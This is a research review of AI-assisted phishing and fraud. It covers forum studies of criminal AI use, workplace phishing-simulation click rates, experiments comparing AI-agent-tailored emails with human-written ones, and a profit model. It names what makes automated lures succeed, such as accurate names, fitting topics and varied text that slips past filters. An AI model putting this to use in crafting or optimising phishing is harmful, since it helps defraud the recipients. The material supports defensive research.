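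The study, first posted in March 2026, found little disruption overall. AI coding tools saved experienced programmers some time but helped beginners little, partly because beginners could already get ready-made attack scripts and partly because they couldn't fix the code when it broke. Chatbots sold as uncensored criminal assistants attracted great excitement and many requests for free access, but hardly any reports of success. The apparent developers of one such product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

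Hughes and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that routine work such as administration, dealing with customers and cashing out is a key barrier to growth in cybercrime. But on the forums they studied, they found no market for AI services that automate cashing out, which is what one would expect if AI had left that barrier in place.

They later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. By then, forum members widely used Claude for ordinary programming, and agents had begun to do some administrative chores and run bots. In a typical thread from these months, someone announces a finished AI-assisted project and then complains that it makes no money. The projects were mostly software, not phishing campaigns, but their owners had the same trouble turning easily produced work into income.

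As an exception, Hughes and colleagues report that AI had made a real difference in bot farming (running large numbers of fake accounts), in approach emails (the first messages to potential victims), and in social frauds such as romance scams. They conclude that the fast production of convincing phishing emails and conversations, along with other routine tasks, had been far more prominent than any change in hacking. This exception supports the mass-attack view, on which AI should make approach emails cheap to produce.

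There is less evidence about emails than that conclusion suggests. Most of the examples involve spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the forums offer little direct insight into AI-assisted fraud against companies and consumers, which more professional groups seem to carry out.

In romance scams, where the evidence is better, AI did not make it easy to earn money. Scammers complained that potential victims had become warier and some now turned to chatbots for romance instead. Some scammers moved towards fewer, more personal conversations and charged more for them. Herley's model similarly predicts that each victim is worth less once everybody can automate the same attack.

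AI also helped people who ran bots and scams hide the regular patterns that platforms use to detect automation. This complicates the sceptics' case, which treats delivery as a separate obstacle that AI-written text does not reduce. A filter that looks for the same text in thousands of emails works less well when every email is different. AI-written text may therefore make delivery easier too, although the forum members still had to do a lot of manual work to avoid bans.

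Forum posts are an imperfect guide to what criminals do. The archive covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and shows little about organised crime or states. People who have found a profitable method also have reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would normally lead to a trade in tools and guides, and that they would have seen this trade.

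That reply works well for specialised criminal software but less well for AI agents, because attackers can get them from ordinary companies. The study describes forum members who asked for bots that behave more like humans and were told to use a mainstream company's agent. No criminal market for such bots developed because there was no need for one. The absence of a trade in phishing agents could have the same explanation.

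### Where in a fraud AI comes up

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a fraud criminals associate with AI. It draws on 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026, collected from nine communities on Dread, a large English-language forum on the Tor anonymity network. The study assigns each community to one of six stages of fraud, from acquiring hacking tools to laundering the proceeds.

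Of all the posts and comments, 1,102 (0.3%) mentioned AI. A post or comment counted if it contained at least one of 32 expressions, including product names such as ChatGPT and WormGPT and terms such as "deepfake".

| Stage | Posts and comments | AI events | Share of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (hacking tools and infrastructure) | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition (stolen cards and personal data) | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
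| Technique (fraud methods) | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity (forged documents) | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution (fraud against banks) | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction (laundering and cash-out) | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Only eight of the 1,102 events come from the execution and extraction stages, but those stages contain less than 5% of the posts and comments. An even spread of AI talk would have put about 52 events there. The hacking community accounts for most of the remaining gap. Without it, an even spread would have put about 24 events in those stages. Eight is still low, but much less so than the comparison with 1,102 suggests.

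AI also reached these stages late. Sundriyal and colleagues found no mention of it in either stage before ChatGPT's release. The first mentions appeared in the execution community in May 2024 and in the extraction community in February 2025.

The count probably misses some relevant posts. The list of expressions doesn't include the bare term "AI", so a fraudster who wrote "I let AI answer the emails" would not be counted. A post's stage depends on its community, not its topic, so a question about cash-out in the general fraud community counts as technique. An AI event is only a mention, which could be a joke, a news story or a complaint, and someone who uses a model every day may never bring it up. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the low numbers reflect a real limit, slow adoption or the way people talk on a semi-public forum.

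Laundering seems to need a lot of discussion. Posts in the extraction community drew a median of four comments, compared with two or three in the communities for other stages. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that each case may need its own solution, or that mistakes are serious enough for people to seek advice. Either explanation would fit the view that cashing out is hard, but they also note that members of a small community may reply to each other more.

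Both sides would expect talk of AI to concentrate on the early stages of fraud, so this pattern doesn't settle the argument. Reconnaissance and writing happen early, and if AI made them easier, the people discussing methods and tools would be the first to mention it. The sceptics' case also depends on cash-out limiting how much fraud takes place, which no count of forum posts can establish. The Dread data suggest that AI had hardly begun to make cash-out easier by January 2026. Those data end that month and the Cambridge data end in July, so neither study could detect a change in the autumn of 2026.

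## How often people fall for phishing in workplace field studies

The mass-attack view and the sceptics' case are both about what cheap tailored emails would change, so testing either requires knowing how employees respond to ordinary phishing. Many employers collect this data by sending staff simulated phishing emails and recording who clicks. The most informative exercises assign emails and training at random, so that researchers can separate the effect of an email from differences between the people who received it.

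### Ten lures at one health system

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month simulated phishing experiment run in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. About once a month, each of the 19,789 full-time employees in the experiment received one simulated phishing email, drawn from a set of ten, and failed the test if they clicked the link.

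The health system randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. In four of the groups, people who clicked saw a training page, which could be static or interactive, and either generic or about the email they had just fallen for. In the fifth, the control group, they saw an error page that did not mention phishing. It also varied the order of the emails within each group, so that a run of easy-to-spot emails late in the year would not be mistaken for learning.

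| Subject of the email | Recipients | Click rate per email sent |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 4,931 | 1.8% |
| Problem with a login account | 12,720 | 1.9% |
| Enrolment in staff benefits | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 15,683 | 9.0% |
| OneDrive document | 18,438 | 9.2% |
| Docusign document | 23,526 | 9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 17,359 | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 17,676 | 18.6% |
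| Dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 17,923 | 30.8% |

Across all the emails, the click rate was about 12.7%. The email about vacation policy drew 17 times as many clicks per recipient as the one about Outlook passwords, and four times as many as another email about staff benefits. Each email went to thousands of people, so none was based on research into an individual. If a tailored AI-written email gets a 30% click rate, the tailoring may have contributed little, since a well-chosen topic can do as well. Studies of AI-written phishing therefore need to send a generic email to comparable people to measure the effect of tailoring.

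In the first month, 9.7% of the employees clicked. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, 25.9% at least twice and 3.5% at least four times. The 56% is a running total, which can only rise, so it doesn't mean that people became more careless. The university's own article, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes the rise as more employees falling for phishing as time went on. Passing one test is weak evidence that an employee will pass the next, since hundreds ignored seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

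Training reduced the click rate by 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over the ten emails, the rate was 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the trained groups. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimate that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% in relative terms. The university's article says that training reduced the likelihood of clicking by 2%, which sounds like a relative reduction but is the 1.7 points rounded up.

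Training made almost no difference to how many people fell for the most effective email. The vacation message fooled 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group. One likely reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than people who received the same training and did not finish it, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely to finish and less likely to click. The error page may have made some of the control group suspicious, in which case the experiment slightly understates the benefit of training.

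### Similar rates in other workplaces

Three other large studies give similar click rates. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an ETH Zurich study with a company that sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm with one email each. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns that a US university ran between 2016 and 2020.

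| Study | Workplace | Employees | Emails per person | Click rate per email sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Health system | 19,789 | Up to 8 | 12.7% |
| Lain and colleagues, emails without warnings | Logistics, finance and transport company | About 4,900 | 8 | 10.1% |
| Rozema and Davis | Financial technology firm | 12,511 | 1 | 10.4% |
| Hydari and colleagues | University | 19,341 | 10 on average | 12.5% |

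Lain and colleagues report a lower overall click rate, 5.67%, because two-thirds of their participants saw each simulated email under a warning that it looked suspicious. The rate was about 3.5% with a warning and 10.1% without one. Both figures are useful because a real attacker's email might or might not trigger a warning.

The four workplaces had similar rates partly because of how employers design these tests. An employer that wants to train people has little use for an email that fools nobody or everybody. A rate of 10% to 13% is therefore a reasonable baseline for a plausible generic email that reaches an inbox, but its topic can easily move the rate to 2% or 30%.

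The studies agree less about training. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, the group assigned to see a training page after a mistake took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attachment, compared with 2,155 in the equally large group without training. In a follow-up survey, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack.

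A later experiment suggests why training sometimes helps even though people don't read it. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails to each of 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Of those who entered their login details, some saw a training page, some got only an email the next morning warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training, and some were told nothing. Among people who had failed once, 23.6% of those told nothing failed exactly one more test and 7.9% failed all three. The figures were 21.2% and 0.7% with the training page, and 14.0% and 1.5% with the warning email alone. The warning did about as well as the training, so the benefit seems to come from being reminded that phishing exists.

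Rozema and Davis found no significant effect of training. The click rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% among untrained employees. But the untrained group had only 462 people, about 45 of whom clicked, so the margin of error on the difference is nearly three percentage points either way. A benefit as small as the 1.7 points that Ho and colleagues found would be hard to detect. The two results are therefore compatible, and the title of Rozema and Davis's paper makes a stronger claim than a control group this small can support.

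### Rating how hard a lure is to spot

If the choice of email can change the click rate 17-fold, a company can lower its rate just by sending emails that are easier to spot. Ten click rates in a set of slides from NIST, the US standards institute, range from 3.2% to 49.3%. NIST developed the Phish Scale to put such rates in context. The scale uses two scores to rate how difficult a phishing email is for a person to detect. *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains both scores in detail.

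The first score is the number of cues, or features that might give the email away. Fewer cues make the email harder to detect. There are 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, a generic greeting, a disguised link and an offer that is too good to be true. An email with one to eight cues has "few", one with nine to 14 has "some", and one with 15 or more has "many".

The second score, premise alignment, measures how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. The person rating the email gives each of five elements an even number from 0 to 8:

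premise alignment = workplace process + relevance to the job + fit with current events + worry about not clicking − earlier training or warnings.

A total alignment score of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. Dawkins and Jacobs describe strong alignment as close to spear phishing.

Suppose a fake invoice contains six cues. For a clerk who pays suppliers, it might score 8 + 8 + 4 + 6 − 4 = 22, which is strong alignment. Six cues count as few, so the email is rated very difficult to detect. For a nurse, the same invoice might score 2 + 0 + 4 + 2 − 4 = 4, which makes it only moderately difficult. The scale therefore separates two ways an AI agent could make an email harder to detect. It could write better, which removes cues, and it could research the recipient to find a story that fits.

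Rozema and Davis tested the scale on 19 email templates. The click rate rose with difficulty, from 7.0% for easy emails to 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones, but difficulty accounted for less than 1% of the variation in who clicked. Rozema and Davis doubt that the scale will stay useful for AI-written phishing, which lacks many of the traditional flaws. If almost every email has few such flaws, counting them no longer separates the hard emails from the easy ones.

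Rozema and Davis's data contain one hint that training might help against the emails most like targeted phishing. Training lowered clicks on hard emails by nine to ten percentage points more than it did on easy ones. They treat the overall pattern as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 would normally count as significant. The comparison probably depends on fewer than 200 untrained people who received a hard email, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

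### Why one click is almost certain in a large company

An attacker looking for a way into a company may not care who lets them in. If each of n recipients has a probability p of clicking, and the clicks are independent, the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a click rate of 4% per delivered email, slightly more than Lain and colleagues found for emails with warnings, an attacker who emails 100 people has about a 98% chance of getting at least one click. Each recipient has a 96% chance of not clicking, so the chance that none of them clicks is 0.96^100, or 1.7%. With 17 recipients, the attacker has an even chance of a click.

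| Click rate per delivered email | 1 recipient | 10 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| 12% | 12% | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

If only ten people in a company can approve payments, raising the click rate from 4% to 30% raises the chance that at least one of them clicks from 34% to 97%. A more convincing email makes little difference when the attacker can write to 100 people and needs any one of them to click. By this arithmetic, better lures help most when the attacker needs a particular person or a small group.

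Clicks are not independent, because some people are consistently more likely to click than others. In the university data, people who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between employees. They estimate that the click and the training page it triggered raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

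The San Diego results show the same concentration. Employees received an average of about seven and a half emails. If every employee had had the same 12.7% chance of clicking on each email, about 64% would have clicked at least once. Only 56% did, because some employees clicked several times.

These differences matter most when an attacker keeps writing to the same person. Suppose a tenth of a very large company's staff click on 40% of phishing emails and the rest never click, for an average click rate of 4%. An attacker who sends one email to each of 100 randomly chosen employees has a 98% chance of getting at least one click. An attacker who sends 100 emails to one randomly chosen employee has only a 10% chance, because nine in ten employees never click.

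Copies of the same email sent to many people tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a filter stops a whole campaign half the time, and 8% of recipients click when it doesn't. The average click rate is again 4% per email sent, but the chance of at least one click among 100 recipients is now about 50%.

Employees can also stop a campaign by reporting it. Lain and colleagues estimate from the reporting times in their experiment that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between eight and 25 would report it, and one would probably do so within five minutes. The company could then delete the other copies, but it would have to be quick. In Rozema and Davis's study, the first report came before the first click for only nine of the 17 templates that drew both.

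An AI agent that writes a different email to each person could weaken this protection. Catching one email, through a report or a filter, would help less in finding the other 99. Clicks would then be closer to independent, and the 98% figure would be more accurate, even if tailoring didn't change the average click rate. None of these studies tested this, because they all sent the same few templates to large numbers of people.

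### From a click to a loss

Real attackers have to get past email filters, which simulations usually bypass. UC San Diego Health set its email system to let the simulated messages through, but it set the rules wrongly for one control cohort in each of two months, and Microsoft's Office 365 quarantined nearly all of the emails to those people. Microsoft's filters may have recognised the templates, which came from a commercial library, so a newly written email might be more likely to get through. Still, the error shows how far the click rate per email sent can fall below the rate per email delivered. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), the health system receives about 30 million emails a month and its email gateway blocks half of them.

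Some recorded clicks come from security software, which often opens links to check them. Ho and colleagues had to discard clicks from Microsoft's own systems. People also click out of curiosity and then leave. Lain and colleagues counted a test as failed only when someone entered login details, because many people open a suspicious website to judge whether it is genuine.

The share of clicks that lead to a stolen password varies widely between studies. At the university, the click rate was 12.5% and the rate of entering login details was 3.0%, about a quarter as high, although the 3.0% comes only from campaigns that asked for login details. In the 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action. This figure is probably too high because, for emails with attachments, the company could record a click only if the employee also enabled macros. The company also did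 not check whether the passwords people entered were real.

Cisco's 2011 estimates assumed that half of all clicks end in a gain for the attacker. At the university, password theft could not reach that rate, because fewer than half of clicks led to a submitted password. At Lain and colleagues' company, about two-thirds of the dangerous actions would have to end in a gain to reach it. No simulation can measure how often such actions end in a gain, because nobody tries to use the passwords or move any money.

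In a hypothetical campaign, an attacker sends 10,000 emails and filters stop 90% of them. Of the 1,000 people who receive one, 120 (12%) click, and 30 of those (a quarter) enter a working password. If the attacker can make money from one password in ten, the campaign has three victims. Doubling the click rate would double that number, but so would getting 20% of the emails past the filters instead of 10%, or making money from one password in five.

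Simulations are also a poor measure of susceptibility to business email compromise, in which the victim may never click on anything. An accounts clerk who ignored every link but answered a fake supplier's question about an invoice would have passed all the tests at San Diego. The company in the 15-month study had planned to simulate this kind of fraud with an email that appeared to come from the chief executive, but cancelled the simulation after it confused staff.

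## How machine-written targeted emails compare with human-written ones

The large workplace exercises used generic emails, so they can't show how much tailoring adds or whether a machine tailors as well as a person. To compare machine and human tailoring, researchers also need targeted emails from a skilled human writer.

In 2023, Julian Hazell had language models write phishing emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, using facts from Wikipedia, but he never sent them. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, names him as one of the first to try this. *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, also from 2023, tested phishing emails by sending them to 112 people. GPT-4's emails got about half as many clicks as those of human experts.

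Czybik and colleagues presented an experiment at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. Like the experiment by Heiding and colleagues that produced the four-cent figure, it included generic emails, targeted emails written by a human and fully automated targeted emails. The two teams reached different conclusions about whether the automated targeted emails did as well as the human-written ones.

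### Paid volunteers and forewarned staff

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people in 2024 through flyers and mailing lists around universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers expected "targeted marketing emails". Nobody told them about phishing or that the researchers would record clicks. Each person received one email, and a random draw decided which kind:

- The control group got a piece of real spam about a paid research workshop, which the researchers had reworded until email providers accepted it.
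- The human expert group got an invitation to join a research project. The researchers wrote a single email broad enough for everyone in the group and added each recipient's name.
- The automated group got emails that an AI agent had researched and written for each person, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the writing.
- The last group got emails from the same agent after two researchers had checked them. They changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by only a word or a few words, and corrected the research for 8%.

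Czybik and colleagues worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which regularly sends its staff simulated phishing emails. Their system started with only an email address. It searched the web for the address, read the first five results, condensed them into a profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones, and wrote the email, typically a conference invitation or an offer to collaborate.

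The search found public information for 4,010 of the 7,741 addresses. Of these 4,010 people, 3,310 received an automated targeted email, 100 received a targeted one written by hand, and 600 received a generic one. The other 3,731 could receive only generic emails. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 emails by hand, spending five minutes per person on reading and two on writing.

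The two generic emails were a fake password reset, modelled on the university's earlier exercises, and a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o. A week before the first emails went out, the university told all staff that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete anything suspicious.

| | Heiding and colleagues, click rate per email sent | Czybik and colleagues, click rate per email delivered |
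|---|---|---|
| Generic email by a human | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic email by a machine | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted email by a human | 54% | 24.2% |
| Targeted email, fully automated | 54% | 10.4% |
| Targeted email, automated with human help | 56% | Not tested |

The preprint by Czybik and colleagues reports a 10.0% click rate for the automated emails, but that is the rate per email sent, while its other rates are per email delivered. Recipients clicked on 330 of the 3,177 automated emails delivered, or 10.4%.

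### How much tailoring added

Reported figures for the gain from personalisation in the German experiment differ. The preprint gives a 2.74-fold increase in the click rate, and Czybik and colleagues write in their conference abstract that personalisation "almost triples" the rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives a factor of 2.4 in its text and "three times" in its subtitle.

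The 2.74 comes from comparing all targeted emails with all generic ones, so it includes the emails the researcher wrote by hand. The 2.4 seems to come from dividing 10.0% by 4.1%, which mixes a rate per email sent with a rate per email delivered. If we count only the automated emails and use rates per email delivered, the gain over generic emails is 2.6-fold.

Even that is too high, because most of the generic emails went to people without public information, who were less likely to click. They clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails they received, while people with public information clicked on 5.9%. Some of the addresses in the first group may have been unused, since about 17% of the emails to that group bounced, compared with 9% in the other. Only people with public information could receive a tailored email, so the fair comparison is between their click rates of 10.4% on tailored emails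 and 5.9% on generic ones, a 1.8-fold increase. Only 32 people in that comparison clicked on a generic email, so the margin of error is wide, from about 1.25-fold to 2.5-fold.

The tailored emails also had different topics from the generic ones, and at UC San Diego Health the choice of email alone made a 17-fold difference. The automated emails in Germany did slightly worse than the average generic email in San Diego, though the advance warning probably made them less effective. A generic email on a more tempting subject than passwords or a staff survey might have closed much of the gap with the tailored emails. Isolating the effect of tailoring would require sending the same conference invitation with and without the personal details.

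The experiment with 101 volunteers has the same problem, but worse, because its generic email was recycled spam that asked for money. Its human expert email was personalized only with the recipient's name, yet it did as well as the emails based on individual research. A well-chosen shared pretext seems to have been enough for such a uniform group. Heiding and colleagues doubt that this approach would work on a larger and more varied audience, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

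The volunteers' explanations offer some evidence that tailoring works. About 40% of those in the two automated groups who explained their reaction said the personal content had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the human expert group and none in the control group.

### Why the experiments disagree about human writers

The human-written emails got 2.3 times as many clicks as the automated ones in the German experiment, but the two kinds tied in the experiment with volunteers.

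Differences between the recipients explain why click rates were so much lower in Germany. The volunteers had agreed to receive emails based on details they had supplied, so a message about their field was no surprise. The German staff knew that someone was about to try to trick them. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Baillon and others in which people who received no warning clicked more. But a warning applies to both handwritten and automated emails, so it does not explain why one kind did so much better than the other.

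Small samples explain part of the disagreement. The percentages reported by Heiding and colleagues correspond to 13 clicks among 24 people for the human expert email and 14 among 26 for the automated ones. With so few people, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a 14-point advantage for the human email like the one in Germany. The human email is much less likely to have had 2.3 times the click rate, because the data are hard to reconcile with a ratio above about 1.7.

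A formatting mistake makes the tie even less certain. In 11 of the 24 human expert emails, it turned several lines of text into one long link. Eight of the 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. The mistake may have drawn attention to the link, or the difference may be due to chance. Without those 11 emails, the click rate for the human-written emails would have been 38%, and the paper might have reported that the machine-written emails did better.

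Chance is unlikely to explain the German result. Of the 99 people who received a human-written email, 24 clicked, a rate of 24% with a margin of error from about 17% to 34%. The automated rate of 10.4% is well below that range. However, a single professional phishing researcher wrote all the human-written emails. A less motivated writer working for a fraud gang might do worse, and someone with more than seven minutes per target might do better.

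The human writers also had different tasks. Heiding and colleagues compared emails based on a machine's research into each recipient with one email that humans wrote for all recipients. In the German experiment, the human researcher and the machine both wrote to individuals, using the same kind of search results and the same list of invented senders. The German experiment is therefore a better test of who tailors emails more effectively from the same material, and the human clearly won.

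However, the system that lost used weak models. Czybik and colleagues chose small, freely available ones that ran on a single graphics card because they assumed a criminal who avoids commercial AI services for secrecy, and the university's privacy rules also discouraged their use. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few consenting people, and after reading the generated emails, they judged poor profiles to be the system's main weakness. Heiding and colleagues used much stronger models, and 88% of their agent's profiles were accurate and sufficient, partly because volunteers had given details at sign-up.

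Machine-written and human-written emails get similar results when they don't require research on individual recipients. The two generic emails in Germany had click rates of 3.7% and 4.1%. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), by Bethany and colleagues, describes an 11-month study of about 9,000 university employees. Its machine-written templates, which appeared to come from inside the organisation, were about as effective as the human-written ones. Czybik and colleagues also cite a study by Weinz and others with 36,699 recipients, in which machine-written emails got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and sometimes beat traditional phishing. These results suggest that the German system fell short mainly in working out who the recipients were and what would interest them, and less in its writing.

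The gap matters when only ten people can approve payments and an attacker needs one of them to click. If each person decides independently and clicks at the German rates for people with public information, the chance of at least one click is 45% with a generic email, 67% with an automated targeted email, and 94% with a human-written one.

### Why people with the longest profiles clicked least

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three equal groups by the length of the profile the model had written about them. Emails to people with longer profiles were less convincing, although the researchers had expected more information to make them more convincing.

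| Length of profile | Click rate, automated targeted email | Click rate, generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

All rates are per email delivered, and the last column combines the two generic emails. Tailoring more than doubled the click rate among people with short profiles but barely raised it among people with long ones.

The researchers think this happened because the models handled rich material badly. When a model had only a few facts, it repeated them in a short, specific email, but when it had many, it paraphrased, dropped details and wrote about more general themes. To support this, the researchers measured how many words carried over from one step to the next. The overlap between the search results and the profile was greatest for short profiles and smallest for long ones. Emails based on long profiles also shared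 slightly fewer key terms with the profile.

These measurements don't fit the click rates well. The overlap fell sharply between short and medium profiles, from 0.40 to 0.28 on the researchers' scale, yet those two groups clicked at almost the same rate. It fell further, to 0.20, for long profiles, where the click rate halved. The share of the profile's words that reappeared in the email hardly differed, with a median of 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others, and such a small loss of detail seems unlikely to halve the click rate.

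Another possibility is that the people in this group differed from the other recipients. Someone with a long public record at a university is probably a senior academic, who may already receive many unsolicited conference invitations and ignore most of them. That would explain why this group resisted the tailored emails in particular. They don't seem to have been more careful in general, because they clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, though only ten of them did.

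Profile length is also a poor measure of how much the public can find out about someone. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes blended people with similar names, which could make a profile longer and the email worse. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to use the same people and randomly vary how much information the model receives about each one.

### Details that help and details that hurt

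Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied the amount of detail in phishing emails, using a survey rather than real inboxes. They asked 180 working adults in the US for their name, employer, job title, duties, a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for most participants, two at each of four levels of detail, ranging from the employer alone to all of the information.

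The participants knew the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was, from 0 to 100, and said what they would do with it. Each additional level of detail raised the rating by 2.4 points and the odds of saying they would click by 28%. From the lowest level to the highest, that adds up to about seven points and roughly doubles the odds. More information about the same person made the emails somewhat more convincing, which suggests that the amount of information alone was not the problem in Germany.

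The participants had supplied the facts themselves, whereas an agent would have to find the coworker and the project on its own. Even so, participants considered some details in the emails wrong or vague. They said that details that fitted their role and routine made an email more believable, but that incorrect, vague or out-of-place details made them suspicious. This kind of survey is useful for comparing emails, but people who say they would click on an email they know is fake may behave differently at work.

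*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026) describes a student experiment in Milan with an automated system, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, that also started from an email address. Eight of 28 students clicked on its targeted emails, while one of the 27 who received a generic email clicked on it. But the two groups were not comparable. The students who got targeted emails had signed up through courses on cybersecurity and machine learning, while the others came from a list supplied by the university's IT department and received their email about three weeks later.

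The differences within the group of volunteers are more informative.

| Targeted emails in Milan | People who clicked |
|---|---|
| Topic matched the recipient's interests | 7 of 14 |
| Topic was generic or didn't match | 1 of 14 |
| Correct name | 8 of 23 |
| Wrong name | 0 of 5 |

Maroni concludes that a correct name is essential. That is plausible, but five people are too few to establish it. Even if each of them had the same 35% chance of clicking as those whose names were right, there would be a 12% chance that none clicked. The result for topics is stronger, although people whose interests are easy to find online may also be more inclined to click. Two students replied to point out mistakes, one about their name and the other about their interests.

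Such mistakes were common in this system. Maroni also tested it on 200 people who had their own websites, without sending them anything. The topic it chose suited the profiles it had found in 85.5% of cases but suited the actual person in only 50.5%, largely because the system had picked out the wrong person's accounts. A fluent email on a sensible topic can still fail if the model has confused two people with the same name.

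Tailoring to a group avoids this risk. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a 2025 thesis at Utrecht University, describes a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm in which emails that AI tailored to the organisation did better than emails it tailored to the individual. This fits the success of the shared email that Heiding and colleagues sent to their volunteers. An attacker who knows where people work may already have most of what is needed, and searching for personal facts as well risks getting them wrong.

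### What stronger models might change

All these experiments used models well behind the best of December 2026, and those in the German system were small even when they were new. The best current models are far better at searching the web in many steps and checking what they find. They are therefore most likely to improve the research, where the weaker systems lost most of their advantage. They should less often confuse two people or bury the one useful fact in a long profile, but they can't use facts that aren't online.

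AI-written phishing emails improved quickly between 2023 and 2024. Heiding and colleagues judged that 25% of the AI-written emails in their earlier study had needed no changes, compared with 71% a year later. The click rate for fully automated emails also rose, but it caught up with the rate for human experts partly because the experts' click rate per email sent fell from 74% to 54%. The two studies used different emails and volunteers, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure how fast the models improved.

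There is no good reason to treat the 24.2% for handwritten emails as an upper limit on what more advanced models could achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do. One researcher wrote those emails, spending seven minutes per person, and a generic email about vacation policy did better in San Diego.

BIFOLD argues that the true effect of tailoring is probably larger than the experiment found, because the models were simple and the staff had been trained and warned. Stronger models should widen the gap between tailored and generic emails. Leaving out the warning might not, because unwarned staff also click more on generic emails. In San Diego, where generic emails already had an average click rate of 12.7%, a tailored email would have needed a click rate of about 23% to achieve the same 1.8-fold gain.

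Almost everyone who received a real email in the two main experiments studied or worked at a university. Universities publish unusually detailed information about their staff, and academics routinely receive unexpected invitations from strangers. An agent would find less information about a warehouse worker or a retired person, who would also have less reason to expect such a message, so these click rates are a poor guide to how often an automated email would succeed with them.

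## What a targeted attack costs with and without automation

A human-written email can get more clicks than an automated one and still earn less profit, because the attacker has to pay someone to write it. Heiding and colleagues claim that automation makes phishing up to fifty times more profitable, based on a model that combines click rates, wages and computing costs. Anyone can rebuild the model from the published figures, and several of its inputs need changing.

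### How the profit model works

The expected revenue from one email is

revenue = payoff × click rate × conversion rate,

where the payoff is what the attacker takes from each successful victim. Subtracting the labour (time multiplied by an hourly wage) and a flat sum for each email gives the profit. Heiding and colleagues then divide by the time spent to get a profit per hour of human work. The wage stands for what the attacker could earn in an ordinary job, so a profit of zero means that phishing pays as well as working.

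They set the payoff at $136 and try conversion rates of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%. The table uses the middle one.

| | Generic email | Human expert email | Automated email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate per email sent | 11.5% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Human time per email | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Flat sum per email | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Profit per hour, US wage ($34.55) | −$33.1 | −$31.1 | $65.7 |
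| Profit per hour, global average wage ($2.25) | −$0.8 | $1.2 | $98.0 |

The $65.7 is the profit from one hour of work. Fourteen of the 26 people who got an automated email clicked, so the expected revenue is $136 × 14/26 × 0.0235, or $1.72 per email. Subtracting a flat five cents, four for computing and one for the domains the emails come from, leaves $1.67. At one minute per email, a person handles 60 emails an hour and makes $100.26, or $65.7 after subtracting the wage of $34.55.

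### What the fifty-fold figure compares

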